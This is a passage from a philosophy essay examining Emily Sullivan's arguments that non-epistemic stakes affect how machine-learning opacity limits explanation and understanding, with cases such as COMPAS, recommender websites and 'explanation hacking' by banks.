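They also argue that nobody fully understands why networks do well on new examples. Networks can memorise randomly shuffled labels, so they could presumably memorise real ones, yet they learn something from real labels that works on new data. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, think that some of this ignorance may be permanent. Training is sensitive to the initial weights and the data, and each adjustment affects later ones. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn.

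Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network may succeed for the wrong reasons, and suggest that a mathematical guarantee of good performance on new cases would make this less likely. This seems too optimistic, because such guarantees usually assume that the new cases are like the old ones. The pneumonia network might have predicted deaths among new hospital patients very well and still been wrong about patients at home.

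Räz and Beisbart's better argument is that researchers must find out which features a network relies on before they can tell whether those features are misleading, and this requires knowledge of the network. Link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are therefore not independent obstacles. Räz and Beisbart accept that a poorly understood network can reveal correlations or suggest hypotheses, but they deny that it can explain why something happens.

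Sullivan's 2022 paper doesn't discuss Räz and Beisbart's objection, but she concedes much of it in describing the internal problem. She says there that the limits of extraction methods can prevent explanation when the stakes are high, though not for certain low-stakes phenomena. Their objection doesn't depend on the stakes, so they still disagree with her about the low-stakes cases.

Sullivan's reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech suggests how she would reconcile the two papers. Tamir and Shech compare some details of a model to the colour of a map's ink, which doesn't matter, and others to its layout, which may. Sullivan denies that the two differ in kind, because which details matter depends on the target. Even the programming language matters if the target is how a model behaves in real use. She says that how much people need to know about a network's workings depends partly on the risk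 of error. In her view, the network's important features matter because they help researchers reduce link uncertainty. But she maintains that the problem is "largely" external, since people generally know enough about a model's main decision points.

This is consistent with the earlier paper, which already required some high-level knowledge of the model. Whether people generally know enough is an empirical question, and the results from *Pando* and the autoencoder tests are not encouraging. Tamir, Shech and Sullivan agree that researchers need to know less about a model if several extraction methods identify the same features. That is reasonable only if the methods don't share a flaw. For example, guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM could have produced matching results for a network whose weights were random.

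### Interpretable models, reliable models and openness about values

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should use opaque models for high-stakes decisions, because explanations of them "must be wrong". She recommends interpretable models of similar accuracy instead. This would solve the internal problem, since researchers could read the dependences directly, but not the external one. The interpretable pneumonia model contained the same misleading pattern about asthma, and its advantage was that people could see the pattern.

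Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on the other hand, argue that reliability can give people good grounds to trust a system they can't see into. Peters (2024) takes a similar view in *Living with Uncertainty* and points out that even science done entirely by humans involves a risk of error. Sullivan mentions Durán and Formanek in a footnote and allows that some high-stakes uses may need less transparency, but she sets deployment aside. One can therefore agree with Durán and Formanek about use and with Sullivan about explanation. Still, a model is reliable only at a particular task, and the pneumonia network's accuracy did not make it a reliable guide to who could safely stay at home.

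Rune Nyrup asks how far transparency can help people deal with the values that shape a model. Explanation methods examine only a few of the possible changes to an input, and many people can't interpret the results. Knowing which features mattered is also of limited use without knowing how those features are related in the world. Designers could instead disclose the values behind their choices, but this would not reveal shortcuts they never intended. In one of Nyrup's examples, a program for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to be photographed next to a ruler.

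Nyrup's argument raises a difficulty for Sullivan. Scientists often value machine learning because it finds correlations that nobody knew about, but in these cases they have the least outside knowledge to judge a model by. When the stakes are also high, Sullivan's two demands may be hardest to meet for the models that interest scientists most.

### When a simplified explanation deceives

Rudin is right that a simplified explanation of a complex model will be false in some respects. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that this need not matter, because science is full of useful falsehoods, or idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this barely affects the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed, to save computing effort, that nitrogen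 from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms.

Sullivan adopts, as a working hypothesis, an account of idealisation on which a legitimate simplification distorts only what makes no difference. She considers two main ways to test an explanation of a model against this standard. The first checks whether the simplified version gives the same output as the model for every input, though the best method in one comparison reached only about 85 per cent agreement. The second removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. Either test could be relaxed to require only that the probability of success exceed some threshold, and her 2022 argument suggests that this threshold should rise with the stakes.

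Sullivan knows of no existing experiment that captures the removal test, though the measure that keeps only the important features comes close. The removal test also has a weakness that matters in high-stakes cases. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with large debts and also anyone of a certain race. It refuses an applicant who meets both conditions, and the explanation mentions only the debts. If we remove the information about race, the model still refuses the loan, so the explanation passes the test even though it hides the discrimination.

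Sullivan therefore also asks what an explanation is for and how its audience will understand it. Physicists know where the ideal gas law is false, but a loan applicant may know nothing about how the bank's model works. If the model refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's race, advice to pay off debts can still be legitimate, because the applicant can't change their race. The advice becomes deceptive if the bank presents the debts as the reason for its decision.

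## Do the stakes change what counts as an explanation or as understanding?

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, the chapter in which she discusses the pneumonia network, Sullivan had already argued that how much someone needs to know about a model to give an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. So even after researchers have accepted a model, non-epistemic values still affect what counts as an adequate explanation and when we should credit someone with understanding.

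In the earlier cases, researchers wanted the mole and face networks to help them understand something else, such as skin cancer or sexual orientation. In most of the chapter's cases on these two points, people want to know why a program made a particular decision or recommendation, so the program is itself part of the target. Learning more about the program then means learning more about the target, and link uncertainty hardly matters. Even if the stakes do affect how well people must understand a program, we need a further argument to show that they affect how well scientists must understand a disease.

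### Explanations that need not be true

Amazon tells shoppers that it is recommending a product because people who bought one item also bought another. If the purpose of this notice is to sell things, Amazon can test several versions and keep the one that sells most. If the purpose is to make shoppers trust the site, Amazon can ask them how much they trust it. Either way, the notice does not have to describe accurately how the program chose the product, so a company can write a persuasive notice even if its program is opaque to it. If the purpose were to help shoppers understand the program, the notice would have to be true, or at least true enough, and this one would tell them too little.

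One might object that a notice with no real connection to the program isn't an explanation. Sullivan replies that this assumes explanation has one particular function. Computer scientists already use the word for things that aim at trust or satisfaction, and she would rather distinguish the functions than correct their usage. But on this usage, we can explain an opaque program only in the sense that we can make something up without knowing how it works. Sullivan may have become less comfortable with this usage, because the full title of her 2024 paper on idealisation refers to deceptive "explanations", with the second word in quotation marks.

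### The prisoner and the patient

Values can also matter when the purpose is to help someone understand. Sullivan starts from Angela Potochnik's observation that researchers' interests affect which simplifications they can accept. For example, researchers using the same model of how cooperation evolves will simplify different things depending on whether they are studying genetic differences or learning. Sullivan adds that the interests of the person receiving the explanation and the kind of decision involved also matter.

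Sullivan compares COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, with HRisk+, an imaginary program that estimates the risk of certain cancers. Doctors use HRisk+ to choose patients for extra screening or for trials of new treatments. Both programs are opaque, use postcodes, and belong to companies that keep the details secret. She supposes that living in a certain postcode makes people more likely to be arrested, because of how the police operate there, and more likely to get cancer, because the area contains an old toxic waste site.

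A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she needs screening because cancer is more common where she lives. But if a judge refuses parole because reoffending is more common where the prisoner lives, the prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what he would do, not on what people like him do. Similarly, a doctor may base a treatment on what worked for a patient's identical twin, but a judge may not base a sentence on what a defendant's twin did. Sullivan thinks the judge must also connect the statistics to facts about this prisoner that matter to fairness and justice, though she doesn't think the judge must ignore postcodes or leave them out of the explanation.

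The two programs also raise different worries about bias. Race can arguably be useful in medicine, since white patients are at greater risk of melanoma, though this use is contested. American judges are not allowed to base sentences or parole on race or on proxies for it. The prisoner therefore has a reason to find out whether COMPAS is using his postcode as a proxy for race, which requires knowing more about the program than the patient needs to know.

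However, the two explanations differ in quality as well as in moral setting. The waste site causes cancer, but the police operations cause arrests rather than crimes. COMPAS may track what the police do rather than what offenders do, which would be a defect even if nobody's freedom were at stake. We can remove this difference by supposing that the waste also makes people more violent. The postcode would then be as good a guide to crime as to cancer, but the prisoner would still object.

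This suggests that Sullivan is right about what the judge owes the prisoner. But the prisoner could understand why COMPAS gave him a high score and still deny that the score justifies keeping him in prison. Sullivan notes that people often want an explanation in order to justify an action, and that such explanations have their own standards. So the prisoner seems to need a different kind of explanation than the patient does, rather than the same kind held to a higher standard.

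### Choosing the convenient explanation

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out that a single decision can have several true explanations, and that different methods can produce different ones. This gives the people who explain decisions a lot of freedom. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that this freedom is open to abuse. They discuss recourse explanations, which tell people what they could feasibly do to get a different decision, and compare explanation hacking to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. Suppose a bank's model would have approved an applicant's loan if she had either opened a savings account with the bank or paid off a credit card. If the bank mentions only the savings account, and does the same with every applicant it can, it will gain customers without telling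 anyone anything false. Each of these explanations would pass a test of faithfulness.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also discuss pre-registration, in which scientists publish their method of analysis before they see the results. A bank could commit in advance to a method of choosing explanations. This would stop it from picking whichever reason suited it in each case, but it could still choose a method that it knew would favour its own products.

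Their main proposal is that explanations should aim at understanding instead of recourse. They distinguish minimal from deep understanding, so this need not mean teaching every applicant how the model works. Relying on recourse alone also has a practical problem. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) show in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow recourse advice and the bank then refits its model to the new data, the model may change so much that the advice no longer works.

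### How many questions are enough?

Sullivan's account of understanding draws on pragmatic encroachment, the view that what is at stake for someone affects whether they know or understand something. Suppose two people read the same station timetable, which correctly lists a 9.10 train. One has nowhere in particular to be, and the other has to get to an important meeting. On this view, the first may know when the train leaves, while the second needs more evidence to know, such as the departure board.

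Sullivan suggests that understanding works in a similar way. People understand something better when they can answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. What she calls full-fledged understanding requires being able to answer enough of these questions, and the stakes help determine how many are enough. Knowing that faulty wiring caused a house fire might be enough for a neighbour, but a fire marshal investigating it would also need to know why the wiring was faulty or what made it fail.

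Suppose there are twenty relevant questions about the fire, and the neighbour and the marshal can each answer eight. If the neighbour needs to answer five and the marshal twelve, only the neighbour has full-fledged understanding, even though they understand the fire equally well. (Sullivan gives no numbers and leaves open where the threshold lies.) The stakes change how much understanding each person needs without changing how much they have.

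Some questions must count for more than others, so just counting them can't be quite right. Knowing that the house would still have burned down if the front door had been blue doesn't help anyone understand the fire. The timetable is also an imperfect analogy, because the traveller needs to be more certain of one fact, whereas the marshal needs to know more facts. Higher stakes could require one without the other. As with the face network, it is easier to see why they would require more certainty than more detail.

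Sullivan's next example compares websites that recommend news articles with websites that recommend doctors. Both use collaborative filtering, which groups similar users and recommends what others in the group liked. She thinks readers can understand why they are seeing an article if they know only that similar users enjoyed it. But choosing a doctor can be a matter of life or death, so people need to know more about how the website works before they understand why it is recommending a particular doctor.

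It would be unwise to choose a surgeon because similar users liked her. But the patient mainly needs to know whether the surgeon is good, and a complete account of how the website works might not reveal that. The surgeon's record would be more useful, even though it doesn't explain why the website recommended her. The high stakes give the patient a reason to be careful about using the recommendation, which is different from understanding it.

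### Zoe and Thijs

In Sullivan's last case, two people are looking for flats on the same website, which explains its recommendations with the phrase "users like you". Zoe needs a flat quickly and knows that such websites can be biased by race, gender or nationality. Thijs has at least six months, doesn't know about these biases, and doesn't belong to a group that they often affect. Sullivan argues that Zoe needs to know more than Thijs about how the website works to understand why she is seeing these flats. "Users like you" might mean people who want a home office and a playroom, or it might mean people from countries that the website treats as non-Western. In the second case, the website may be hiding whole neighbourhoods from her.

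But perhaps Zoe and Thijs are asking different questions. Thijs wants to know why the website recommends these flats, while Zoe wants to know whether it is hiding others because of where she comes from. Nobody denies that different questions need different answers. Sullivan says in her discussion of explanation that two people can both ask "why this decision?" but need different information, because one of them wants to know about bias. This looks more like a concession than a reply, since people who use the same words to find out different things are asking different questions. Sullivan set out in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* to show that values matter even when researchers' interests stay the same, but Zoe and Thijs have different interests.

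It is also doubtful that Thijs understands his recommendations. If the website sorts people by nationality, it sorts him too, and he may be seeing certain flats because of where he comes from. If he thinks they simply match his tastes, he is wrong, even if it matters little to him. Zoe's urgency doesn't clearly raise the standard either. Because delay is worse for her, she may have good reason to take a suitable flat without investigating the website.

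A fairer comparison would give Zoe and Thijs the same question and evidence. Suppose both want to know whether the website uses nationality, and each changes the nationality on their profile and sees the same flats. If the test has missed something, Zoe may end up without a home, while Thijs will lose very little, so Zoe has a better reason to test the website again. But if the website does ignore nationality, it is hard to say what Thijs understands that Zoe doesn't.

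### Accepting, crediting and understanding

Suppose the algae researchers are right that their network relies on farmland and that fertiliser is the cause. They have fairly good evidence for both, but then they learn that the government will stop repairing its sewage works if they blame fertiliser. This might mean that they should collect more evidence before saying they understand the algae, or that other people should be slower to credit them with understanding. Or it might mean that they no longer understand the algae, although the lakes, the network and their evidence have not changed.

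One of these claims can be true without the others. The researchers might understand the algae and still be wise to say nothing until they have checked. A colleague who hasn't seen their evidence might be right not to credit them with understanding the algae, even though they do.

Sullivan's argument in *Inductive Risk* best supports the claim about what researchers should say, because it concerns when to accept that a model explains its target. But she concludes that the stakes affect how far opacity prevents understanding itself. To reach that conclusion, she has to assume that understanding something takes as much evidence as accepting that one understands it. Rudner's argument doesn't show that assumption to be true, since it is only about acceptance.

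In the companion chapter, Sullivan mostly defends the claim about credit, and she describes her subject as "attributions of understanding". But she also writes that understanding "depends on the stakes" and that Zoe must know more to understand, which are claims about understanding itself. The cases don't establish these stronger claims, because they show at most that we would hesitate to say Zoe understands, and we might hesitate only because she has good reason to check.

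The University of Edinburgh lists a later paper by Sullivan, *Value encroachment on scientific understanding and discovery*, as forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

### Objections to pragmatic encroachment

Pragmatic encroachment is controversial even for knowledge. Pascal Engel is sceptical of it, and Duncan Pritchard (2017) supports him in *Engel on pragmatic encroachment and epistemic value*. Critics commonly object that knowledge should depend only on what bears on truth, and the importance of a meeting has no bearing on when the train leaves. Defenders can reply that the evidence doesn't determine how much evidence is enough, so unless knowledge requires certainty, something else has to set the threshold. Practical importance is a natural candidate. Sullivan could say the same about understanding, since nothing about a fire determines how many questions someone must be able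 to answer to understand it. But we could also drop the threshold and just say how well each person understands the fire.

Pragmatic encroachment also seems to make knowledge and understanding unstable. The algae researchers would stop understanding the algae when the government announced its plans, and understand them again if it dropped those plans. Sullivan can answer that they understand the algae as well as before, but that this is no longer enough for full-fledged understanding, just as a ladder can stop being long enough when someone needs to reach a higher window. This answer makes her view more plausible but also more modest, because the stakes no longer affect how well people understand something.

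A simpler account of the timetable case is that the traveller knows when the train leaves but should check anyway, because a mistake would be serious. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, whom Sullivan cites, argue, however, that if you know something, you know it well enough to act on it. It sounds odd to say that you know the train leaves at 9.10 but had better not rely on it. Their argument is harder to extend to understanding, because it doesn't sound odd to say that an engineer understands why a bridge stands up but should still ask someone to check her calculations before it opens.

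Sullivan's scientific cases raise a further problem about whose stakes count. The traveller would miss her own meeting, but if people wrongly accepted the hormone theory, the harm would fall mainly on gay people, not the researchers. Pragmatic encroachment would have to count harm to others, so whether scientists understood something could depend on dangers to people they had never heard of. The claim about acceptance doesn't have this difficulty because, on Douglas's argument, foreseeable harm to others is a good reason for scientists to check before they say they understand.
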